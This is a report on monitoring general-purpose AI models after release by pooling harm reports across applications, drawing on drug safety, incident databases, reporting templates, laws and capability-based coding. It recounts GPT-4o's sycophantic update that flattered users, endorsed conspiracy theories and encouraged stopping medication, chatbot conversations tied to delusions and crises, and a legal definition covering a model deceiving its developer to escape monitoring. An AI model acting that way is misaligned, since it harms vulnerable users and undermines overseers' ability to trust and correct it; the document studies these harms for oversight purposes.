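# Monitoring a Deployed General-Purpose AI Model for Harms by Pooling Reports Across Its Uses

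## Why reports from one application are not enough

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and companies build it into many different products. The same model may draft clinical notes in a hospital, answer a bank's customers and act as a companion in a phone app. Developers test these models before release, but some harms appear only in use, and the people who encounter them are scattered across products with little in common. Post-deployment monitoring is the search for those harms after release. One method is to collect reports from people who suffered or witnessed a harm and pool them across every product that runs on the model. Drug regulators have worked in roughly this way for decades, and much of the method comes from them.

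### From developer to user

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes the usual chain from a model's developer to its user. The developer trains the model. A host runs it on servers and sells access through an API, an interface that other software uses to send the model requests. An application developer then builds a product or workflow, called an application, on top of the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the application into use, such as a hospital that buys a note writer. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. In other cases, different companies fill them. Mistral developed Mistral Large, Microsoft hosts it on Azure, and other firms build on it there.

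Each party sees a different part of how a model is used. Application developers receive their own users' data. The host processes the same data, but its customers expect it not to read that data, though it may still analyse the traffic anonymously for safety. If the model's developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with the hardware can run a copy, and there may be no host able to see much of that use. A hospital hears complaints only from its own patients.

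A model might occasionally drop the word "not" when it summarises. A clinic's note writer could then turn "do not take with alcohol" into "do take with alcohol", and a letting agent's tool could record that a tenant wants to renew when the tenant doesn't. Summarising is a *capability*, meaning an ability of the model that several applications rely on. If a patient drinks with her pills because of the error and collapses, her collapse is an *incident*, meaning a harmful event. A *report* is one person's or organisation's account of a suspected harm. The patient, her daughter and her pharmacist might each send a report about the same incident, though many incidents are never reported.

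The clinic will probably not work out what is going on, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, the fault occurs once in 20,000 summaries, and the clinic's application produces 100,000 summaries a month. This monthly volume is the *exposure*, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. The application therefore causes five incidents a month. If people report one in ten (the *reporting rate*), its makers receive one report every two months on average, and none in about six months out of ten. A careful reader could attribute each reported error to a tired doctor. If forty applications of the same size share the model, together they generate 200 incidents and 20 reports a month, all about a lost negation. If somebody collects these reports in one place and codes them by capability, they form a *signal*, a pattern that justifies investigation. The signal does not by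 itself show the cause, because the forty firms might also share a supplier of speech-recognition software, and that software might be dropping the negation.

Less mechanical harms also appear in more than one application. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI's policy staff looked into this. One of them, Gretchen Krueger, tested the underlying technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Replika was an early example of what could happen when people confided in a general assistant. Similar problems surfaced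 in ChatGPT years later, although the model had changed by then, so the two cases did not come from the same fault.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In a well-known case from April 2025, users caught a fault in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them whatever they wrote. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault was missed before release.

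OpenAI trains an update partly by scoring the model's responses against a set of reward signals and adjusting the model towards those that score well. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with several other changes. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The tests before launch looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those users were also more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it launched the update. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed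 that people prefer flattering answers in side-by-side comparisons and find them unbearable only when every answer is like that. If she is right, a test that scores one answer at a time was unlikely to reveal the problem.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Complaints started at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes worse examples, in which the model's replies encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first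 public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and it thanked everyone who had spoken up. It also wrote that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The whole episode took about four days and involved no formal reporting system. Dai and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. The fault appeared to affect everybody, whatever they used ChatGPT for, so thousands of people could check a complaint against their own screens. It was also easy to show in one screenshot, and often funny. Likes and reposts on Twitter (now X) then pooled the reports in a crude way, pushing the same complaint to the top until OpenAI could hardly miss it. Dai and colleagues call this lucky, which seems right. A fault that affected only people who take medicines on a complicated schedule would have had none of these advantages.

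Public complaint worked less well in this case than it first appears. The version that OpenAI restored came from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counted it among the updates that had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Users noticed when sycophancy jumped over one weekend, but they were much worse at noticing that it had already been too high for a month, and the outcry died down once the jump was gone.

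### The slower case

A more serious problem had appeared that same spring. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. On Reddit, people described relatives and partners who had sunk into "spiritual delusions" over long conversations with the chatbot. Dai and colleagues point out that many of these cases had been running for weeks, so the late-April update cannot fully explain them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes how reports about heavy personal use of chatbots were few until the summer of 2025, when they increased sharply as newspapers took up the story. The Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

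OpenAI did not respond with a rollback, partly because the problem was harder. It built up over many exchanges, and there was no single change to undo. Dai and colleagues speculate that the venue also mattered, because Reddit threads and magazine features describe one person's experience at a time and so make a weaker case that the system itself is at fault. This fits what OpenAI was able to see, since its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. A study by OpenAI and MIT, published that March, had found that the heaviest users fared worst on average. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break, but according to the copy of the Times article hosted by MIT Media Lab, some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea lapsed for months.

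OpenAI did act later, so the statement by Dai and colleagues that no company post had addressed these cases is out of date. On August 4, 2025, OpenAI conceded in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" and introduced the break reminders. In October, it added emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies other than suicide to the tests that every future model must go through (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Using its own measurements and definitions, it also estimated that the latest update had cut undesired responses in this area by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said this was because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and the announcement does not mention harm.

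Whether GPT-4o caused the harms alleged against it is still disputed. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from the model and cites independent research that found newer models safer. It also cautions that an association between long chats and a death does not establish that the chats caused it. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the suicide of Adam Raine, who was 16, and blamed his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

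### What drug safety does after approval

Medicine faced this problem before AI did. The trials a drug goes through before approval are small compared with the population that will take it. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of including at least one case. After approval, millions of people take the drug and cases appear, but each doctor sees at most one. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers in a common database and look for harms that are reported more often than expected. Reporting is voluntary for most doctors and patients, and the drug safety term for this is spontaneous reporting. Stein and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration can respond with a new warning on the label or, at the extreme, by taking the product off the market.

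Pooling reports can reveal who is at risk, as it did with the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the American database for vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, individual clinicians noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in recently vaccinated people. From these separate cases, it looked as if anybody might be affected. Researchers who later analysed the VAERS reports together found that the raised risk appeared to be confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues, who describe this example, add that an earlier breakdown of the same reports by age and sex could have revealed this.

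Drug monitoring is a useful comparison for AI. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a small trial, and forty deployers who each receive one report every two months are in the same position as forty doctors. But AI lacks three features that make drug reports easy to pool.

A tablet of a given name and strength contains the same compound from year to year, but OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. Although Altman posted on X that the company had updated the model in April, OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the change and that its release notes had explained too little. Two reports about GPT-4o, one from early March and one from April 26, therefore describe different versions of the model, and readers need the dates to tell them apart.

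A drug also has a label with approved uses and doses, so a monitor knows roughly where to look for harms. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that anyone managing the risks of a general-purpose system must look beyond its intended uses, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Even the developer may not foresee how people will use its model. OpenAI wrote after the rollback that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier.

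A patient can usually say which pill she took, but users of an AI application often know only its brand, and a patient whose doctor uses an AI note writer may not know that a model was involved at all. Even users who know the brand may not know which model they used. OpenAI now re-routes some sensitive ChatGPT conversations from the model the user was talking to towards a safer one. GPT-4o also stayed available through the API after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so other companies could keep building with it. A person harmed by one of their applications might reasonably believe that the model no longer exists.

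### Who reports, and out of how much use

Monitoring through reports has two recurring difficulties. The first is that reports come only from people who choose to send them. The people who complained in April 2025 were annoyed, online, and able to see that something was wrong, while those who emailed in March thought something wonderful was happening to them. People experiencing a delusion are very unlikely to report it, so the report tends to come from a relative weeks later, if it comes at all. When a harm makes its victims less likely to report it, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

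The second difficulty is that a count of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many people use the product. Nearly 50 crises would be alarming for a product with fifty thousand users. The number is harder to judge for ChatGPT, which has 800 million users a week according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, especially since it includes only the cases that reporters managed to trace. Because OpenAI holds the conversations, it could estimate in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users, some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even that is not a rate of harm, since some people develop psychosis without using a chatbot. OpenAI also warned that the estimate might change materially as its methods improved. Outsiders have less data. Stein and colleagues put the size of the user base first among the data that governments could request from companies, and they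 expect firms to treat a breakdown by sector or use as commercially sensitive. Without such figures, thirty reports about one application and five about another do not show which is more dangerous.

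## Collecting reports that can be pooled

Pooling works only if someone collects the reports in a comparable form. Dai and colleagues call a scheme designed to do this *aggregated individual reporting*.

The administrator, the organisation that runs the reporting scheme, decides which system to monitor and which of the people that system affects can submit reports. The system might be a chatbot, a hospital's note writer or a bank's loan algorithm. The people who report need not be its users. A scheme for ChatGPT could accept reports from a user's partner, and one for a note writer could accept them from patients.

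People then report specific experiences with the system, and the administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves. Some results lead to action. For example, a hospital might find that its AI note-writing tool tends to make mistakes when patients must take a medicine on a schedule. It would then tell the supplier and give its clinicians new guidance. In a hypothetical lending example, a charity collects reports from loan applicants, finds a cluster of refusals among financially healthy Black applicants, and looks for evidence for a discrimination case.

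As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report faults, come close, but companies typically use them to fix faults one at a time and don't look for patterns across the reports.

It helps to write down beforehand what action each result will lead to. A vague finding with no agreed consequence is easy to overrule, as happened with the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

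### Who runs the scheme

A developer that collects reports on its own model has the most information to check them against. It knows when each update was released, can gather more data when a report looks odd, and can change the model or return to an earlier version. But it also controls what happens to unfavorable results, and Dai and colleagues warn that it might define the scheme too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them private.

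Reports are useful even to a developer with good automatic monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. The paper also reviews the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Six of the frameworks mention channels for reporting problems, but only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's mention any way of tracing outputs downstream, where other companies have built on the model. Published frameworks leave out much of what companies do, so actual practice may be better. Still, a developer is likely to receive complaints about its own products but few about the forty applications that other firms have built.

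A client organisation, such as a hospital, sees its own staff's reports in great detail. In a scheme that Dai and colleagues describe, clinicians send free-text notes on an AI note writer's mistakes, and the hospital can compare these with the draft and the clinician's edits. The hospital can't alter the model, but it can change its own rules for using the tool, press the supplier for a fix or stop buying it. Like any single deployer, it will rarely learn on its own that a fault comes from the shared model.

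An outside body, such as a regulator or a charity, starts with almost nothing beyond what reporters send. It can't change the model and may not know when the developer has changed it. Its influence comes through the press, the courts and legislators. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla collected data from YouTube's users through a browser extension called RegretsReporter. The study found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted seeing, and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm. FairFare, which gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, achieved more. Its statistics helped drivers to organise and had a direct effect on legislation. Funding is a common problem for such projects, many of which depend on foundation grants. UberCheats, a widely praised browser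 extension, no longer exists.

An outside body has a large advantage over a developer because it can collect reports about competing models. The statistical tests used in drug safety compare reports about one product with reports about others, and a developer can usually make that comparison only among its own models. So the best arrangement is probably for deployers to pass on their reports, an outside body to pool them, and developers to supply the dates of their updates. Developers and deployers would have to agree to take part, though they have reasons to refuse.

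### What a report needs to contain

A report is ready for pooling when someone unfamiliar with the case can sort it without contacting the sender. Seven fields provide most of the information needed for sorting.

| Field | What the analyst loses without it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Any count for the model. Reports from before and after an update run together. |
| Application | The means of telling a fault in the shared model from a fault in one product, and of looking up the model when the reporter doesn't know it. |
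| Task | Grouping by capability. Lost negations in clinics and in letting agencies stay in separate piles. |
| Date of the incident | The match between a report and a version, and any sight of a rise after an update. |
| Transcript or log | The check that the model made the error, and the chance to reproduce it. |
| Harm | The difference between an annoyance and an injury, and any comparison of how often one harm turns up for different models. |
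| Type of reporter | The ability to see that a rise came from one group, such as the staff of a hospital that had just told them to report more. |

The first field is the most important and the hardest to fill. In the invented example of forty applications that together produce twenty reports a month, if only a quarter of the people reporting know which model they were using, the pool for that model shrinks to five reports a month. Sidhu and colleagues propose a detailed template for incident reports. Its section on the AI system asks for the model's name and version, marking both with an asterisk, but has no line for the name of the application. A developer could fill in this section, as could a deployer whose contract provides those details, but a patient would have to guess or give up.

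A form for the public should therefore ask for the product's name and the date of use, and leave the administrator to identify the model. The administrator can keep a register of which application ran on which model and when, provided that deployers supply the entries. If the clinic's supplier switched models on June 1, a report about a note from May concerns the old model even if it arrives in July. Where a company routes conversations between models, as OpenAI does with some sensitive ones, the register shows only which model was likely used, and the log is needed to confirm it.

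Dates need similar care. The template has separate lines for when an incident began, when somebody detected it and when it ended, and the reporter marks each as known, estimated or unknown. This lets a relative who writes in June about conversations in April give April as an estimate, and the analyst can then leave the report out of any comparison that needs exact dates. The European Commission's draft template also separates these dates but, according to Sidhu and colleagues, does not define the end date. It could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

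Transcripts are the strongest evidence and the most sensitive. A conversation about medicines or suicide can identify a person even with the name removed, and Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from data that looked anonymous. A workable compromise is to store transcripts separately under tight access and pool only the coded fields. The harm may also not be visible in a single exchange. Dai and colleagues distinguish reports like "I typed this and the model replied that" from a report that the model has spent two weeks telling someone's partner that he is a chosen one. The second kind needs a description of the whole period, and the person reporting may never have seen the transcript.

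Official and academic templates differ in how much information they request. The Commission's draft identifies the product by its database number, serial number and software version, and covers harm only to users. The OECD proposes 29 criteria, including how autonomous the system was and which groups were harmed, with children and trade unions among the options. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, wants technical documents such as model cards. Each extra question helps investigators but reduces the number of reports. Sidhu and colleagues would limit the first report to what a reporter can reasonably know, give it a number and let later reports add detail under that number. That also seems right for pooling, because a thousand reports with seven fields each reveal more about a scattered fault than ten reports with sixty.

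### What the public incident databases record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two public collections that hold thousands of entries about harm from AI. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors group it into incidents. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a media-tracking service. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, so the two incident totals are not directly comparable.

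Both collections depend on what journalists choose to cover, so their entries often lack some of the seven fields. A news article usually gives a date, a harm and a company's name, but seldom the model's version or a full transcript. The person who submits it has often only read about the event. Dai and colleagues add that most entries describe events involving AI systems of any kind, such as the New Orleans police using banned facial recognition. An analyst can tabulate such events by type and severity but can learn little from them about how one model behaves.

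The number of entries is also a poor measure of the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. Of the 2025 entries, six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests and three were composite stories, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. From these twelve entries, they estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, a range that must come almost entirely from the composite stories. The OECD monitor can also count one incident twice, because it processes news in a rolling four-day window and may treat a follow-up article a week later as a new incident.

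The databases are still useful to someone running a pooled scheme, as a source of leads and as a lower bound on the number of cases. If a database has recorded twelve cases, at least twelve occurred, unless some of the allegations are false.

### Lessons from vaccines, aviation and banking

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven American reporting systems, mostly in medicine, transport and computer security, to work out how to design one for AI.

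The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), collects voluntary reports of near misses and other safety problems. It protects people who report from civil liability and from FAA penalties, including suspension of a flying certificate, and publishes only anonymised reports. Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with improving safety culture in aviation. AI needs something similar, because a doctor who reports that the note writer dropped a "not" is also admitting that she signed the note without noticing. Her hospital may worry about a lawsuit, and the software company about its reputation. Gailmard and colleagues would protect those who report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. For AI, confidentiality looks better than full anonymity, since the administrator will often need to ask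 for the log.

Gailmard and colleagues favour combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, as American drug safety does, where manufacturers must report side effects and doctors and patients may. For AI, the main developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and everyone else could report anything voluntarily. Keeping the list short prevents minor reports from overwhelming the agency that receives them. They cite the FDA's Sentinel programme for drugs, which started narrowly and widened as it matured.

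Pooling is meant to catch harms like the lost negation, which look trivial individually and would never make a short list. Partly for this reason, some researchers whom Sidhu and colleagues discuss want a duty to report every incident, including near misses. Such a duty would overwhelm the receiving office unless software did much of the sorting, and developers can't report errors that nobody has told them about. The mixed scheme seems better, but only if the voluntary half gets enough staff and attention, because faults spread thinly over many applications will turn up there.

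Gailmard and colleagues also want AI incidents to go through existing systems where possible, so that a fault in a medical device would go to the FDA and one in aviation to NASA's system. This saves money and uses people who know the sector, but it splits reports about one model between agencies, and a letting agent's error has no obvious agency to go to. Gailmard and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest cross-referencing and central intake. At a minimum, every agency's form would need the same fields for model, version and task.

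What happens after a report arrives matters as much. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came out of the complaints taken together. The data could have supported such action, since academics who analysed them in bulk found troubling patterns. Staff at VAERS, the vaccine database, instead look for vaccines with unusually many reports of one side effect, and do little in response to a single report. If an AI scheme never replies, people will soon stop reporting to it. An AI scheme can both reply to individuals and look for patterns if the same form feeds a help desk and a database.

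All eleven systems give the public some access to their data, though several release only summaries or anonymised reports. Such access has been useful in medicine. RADAR, a project American academics began in 1998, investigated drug reactions independently and, by its own published account, revealed some sooner than the FDA did.

### What the law supplies

A few laws now require companies to report AI incidents or monitor for them. The table shows the legal requirements as of October 2026. Its descriptions of reporting duties come from Sidhu et al. and Mengesha et al.

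| Rule | Who must act | What they report or do | To whom | Can outsiders pool it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable | Report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | National authorities | No duty to publish or combine |
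| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on their systems in use | Mainly an internal duty | No |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 3.5 | Developers of systemic-risk models that sign the code | Monitor their models after release | Mainly an internal duty | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the urgent cases | No duty to publish the reports |
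| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents, as in California | The state | No duty to publish the reports |

The European definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm may be indirect, so a patient's collapse caused by a faulty note could count. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot might also count if the company accepts that its system played a part, but a mistake in a tenant's lease renewal would not.

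California's definition is much narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York first tied its reports to death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars of damage, and then adopted California's definition. Neither state's law would cover a fault like the lost negation. Before SB 53 passed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, recommended broader adverse event reporting to understand harms that arise in practice. It also suggested that the number of users could help decide which companies to cover.

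Europe changed its timetable in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act, attributes the change to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists the new dates. The duties for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The guide lists eleven changes, none of them to Articles 55, 72 or 73, so the wording of those articles is probably unchanged. But Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, so on the natural reading they will have little effect until the new dates. The amendments also narrowed the product category, so AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or quality control no longer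 counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The duties on general-purpose models continue, and since July 27, 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand information from their developers, run evaluations and impose fines. That makes the Office the European body most likely to receive reports about several developers' models. It will receive reports only of serious incidents, mostly those that the developers themselves have recognised. Article 72 and the Code of Practice require companies to look for problems more widely, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither prescribes a method for analysing what they find.

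An outside body that wants to pool reports in 2026 therefore has to gather its own. Deployers can make this much easier by requiring suppliers, in their contracts, to state which model and version the application runs on and to give notice before changing either.

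## Coding reports by harm, application and capability

A scheme that gathers its own reports soon holds many accounts of similar errors in very different words. For example, a pharmacist writes that a hospital letter "missed off" a patient's blood thinner, and a letting agent complains that an AI summary of a lease skipped the break clause. To count these together, someone must first label each report from fixed lists, a step known in drug safety as coding. The lists determine which patterns analysts can find later, and lists of industries or products alone would separate these two reports.

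### The case for grouping by capability

The fullest argument for a different grouping comes from medicine. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals monitor a language model by capability instead of task by task. Task-by-task monitoring suited conventional machine-learning models. Such a model learns one job, such as predicting sepsis, from the records of a particular group of patients. Its accuracy falls as the patients change, so a hospital checks it on that job and expects a decline.

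A large language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, is not trained on a hospital's tasks using data from a defined group of patients. Most clinical text probably differs from its training data from the start, so there is no close initial match that could worsen over time. Its performance still varies because medical knowledge changes, staff word their prompts differently, and suppliers update the model. One hospital may also have hundreds of uses for it and keep adding more. Kellogg and colleagues argue that checking each use separately is impractical and hides any weakness that several uses share.

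They illustrate this with a hospital that uses a model for three summarising jobs: accounts of a patient's stay, notes of consultations and instructions for patients going home. Staff occasionally flag missing information in all three, but too rarely in any one to see a pattern. When the flags are grouped together, staff can see that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length. The hospital adds a step that shortens the input, which fixes the problem in all three jobs.

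The hospital is invented, and the paper contains no data. Nobody appears to have published a trial or detailed critique of the method as of October 2026. Related evidence is also limited. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), about an AI agent built into electronic health records, reports that working examples of governance for deployed clinical AI remain rare. It cites a monitoring trial of AI note writers that covered 8,527 consultations and measured documentation time and burnout, but not the accuracy of the notes.

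The proposal's untested assumption is that errors in tasks sharing a capability tend to have a common cause. Where they don't, grouping only mixes unrelated errors. Kellogg and colleagues accept that one fix may not work for every task, and they would still monitor the riskiest uses individually, such as treatment recommendations that no clinician reviews. Their method also relies mainly on measuring the model's outputs, with automated checks and human review of flagged cases, but a reporting scheme can use the grouping without those measurements.

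### Capabilities and dimensions

The published list has ten capabilities in three families.

| Family | Capabilities | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Content transformation | Summarising, extracting information, classifying, simplifying, translating | Writing discharge notes |
| Clinical knowledge | Clinical reasoning, retrieving information | Supporting a clinical decision |
| Governance and meta-control | Checking facts and adherence to standards, refusing unsafe requests, monitoring language and tone | Auditing another model's output |

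A separate list has nine dimensions on which to monitor each capability: accuracy, reasoning, style, sycophancy and refusal behaviour, robustness to changes in the input, equity between groups of people, users' preferences, toxicity, and process (cost, energy and time). The capability describes what the model was doing, and the dimension describes what was wrong with the result. Sycophancy is a dimension because a model can flatter its user while doing different tasks, such as answering a medical question or summarising the user's performance review.

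Kellogg and colleagues also mark which dimensions matter most for each capability. In their earlier preprint (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, November 2025), sycophancy is a priority for decision support, information retrieval and safety guardrails, but not for summarising. Setting priorities this way is sensible for a hospital deciding what to measure, but a reporting scheme should allow every combination of dimension and capability, because part of its purpose is to catch faults that nobody thought to prioritise.

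The list has gaps outside medicine. Someone who spends weeks telling a chatbot about a cosmic mission he believes he has isn't asking it to summarise or translate anything, and whoever codes the report would have to file it under refusing unsafe requests. A scheme for general-purpose models needs at least categories for open-ended conversation, writing code and acting through other software. Kellogg and colleagues call the list preliminary.

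### One report on four axes

An invented case shows how to code a report. A 74-year-old woman is admitted to hospital with an irregular heartbeat, and a cardiologist starts her on a blood thinner. The hospital's AI tool drafts her discharge summary, the letter that tells her family doctor what happened and which medicines she now takes. The draft omits the blood thinner, and a busy doctor signs it. Her family doctor therefore never renews the prescription, and five weeks later she has a stroke. Her pharmacist compares the letter with the hospital's drug chart and sends a report.

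Omissions like this are a realistic worry. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, but when they found inaccuracies, the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

| Axis | Code | Where the coder finds it |
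|---|---|---|
| Harm | Missed medicine; stroke | The pharmacist's account |
| Application | The hospital's discharge-summary tool, by product name | The report form |
| Capability | Summarising, with accuracy as the dimension and omission as the error | The letter compared with the drug chart |
| Model version | The version running on the day of the draft | The register of which application ran on which model |

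The harm axis records what happened to the person. It has two codes here because the pharmacist can show that the woman missed a medicine but can't show that this caused the stroke, since people with an irregular heartbeat sometimes have strokes even on treatment. The code for the missed medicine also links her to patients who lost a drug in the same way and came to no harm.

The omission goes on the capability axis because it is something the model did. If the coder merged everything into one label, "stroke after omitted drug", the letting agent's missing break clause could not be grouped with it. Existing taxonomies of AI incidents are divided in roughly this way. Sidhu and colleagues describe one that classifies the causes of failure and another, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that classifies harms. They see no conflict in using several at once, since each classifies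 a different aspect of an incident.

The version is the one that ran on the day of the draft, even if the supplier changed models before the stroke.

### How fine the categories should be

Broad categories can hide a fault. Suppose omissions from summaries make up 4% of the reports about one model and 1% of those about its rivals, while other summarising errors make up 15% in both groups. If all summarising errors share one category, the analyst compares 19% with 16%, and a fourfold difference shrinks to a ratio of about 1.2. Very narrow categories can contain too few reports to compare. If the pool holds 500 reports about the model, 20 concern omissions, and separate categories for drugs, allergies, dates, lease clauses and so on would soon leave two or three reports in each.

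Drug safety systems largely avoid choosing one level of detail by storing several at once. Regulators and drug companies share an international dictionary called MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which has five levels, with more than 80,000 terms at the lowest and 27 categories at the highest. A patient's "feeling queasy" is a lowest level term. It belongs to the preferred term "nausea", which falls under "nausea and vomiting symptoms", then "gastrointestinal signs and symptoms", and finally "gastrointestinal disorders". The coder chooses only the lowest term, and the dictionary supplies the other four. Analysts can then count at any level without rereading the reports, though regulators usually run their statistics on preferred terms.

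A similar ladder for AI could look like this.

| Level | Pharmacist's report | Letting agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's words | "Missed off her blood thinner" | "Skipped the break clause" |
| Specific error | Medicine missing from summary | Contract term missing from summary |
| Error type | Omission | Omission |
| Capability and dimension | Summarising, accuracy | Summarising, accuracy |
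| Family | Content transformation | Content transformation |

The two reports first fall into the same group at the third level. An analyst can start with that group and move down a level if it looks mixed, or up a level if it is too small.

Two of MedDRA's coding practices are worth copying. Coders record what the reporter wrote without adding a diagnosis, so they code a pharmacist's "dizzy and confused" as dizziness and confusion even if they suspect a stroke. MedDRA also has groups of terms for conditions whose terms are spread across its categories. Many of these groups have a narrow version, with terms that very probably indicate the condition, and a broad version, which adds terms that only might. An AI scheme could do the same for emotional dependence on a chatbot. The narrow version would find reports that describe the dependence outright, and the broad version would also find reports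 that mention only that someone has stopped seeing friends.

Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI techniques drawn up before today's language models, but that constant revision makes it hard to compare one year with the next. MedDRA issues a new version twice a year and marks old lowest-level terms as no longer current instead of deleting them, so old reports keep a valid place. The list of capabilities has already changed, from eight entries in Kellogg and colleagues' preprint to ten in the published paper six months later. "Decision support/question answering" became "clinical reasoning", and a single entry for safety guardrails became three. An AI scheme should therefore store the original text with each report, record which version of the list the coder used, and recode old reports after a change.

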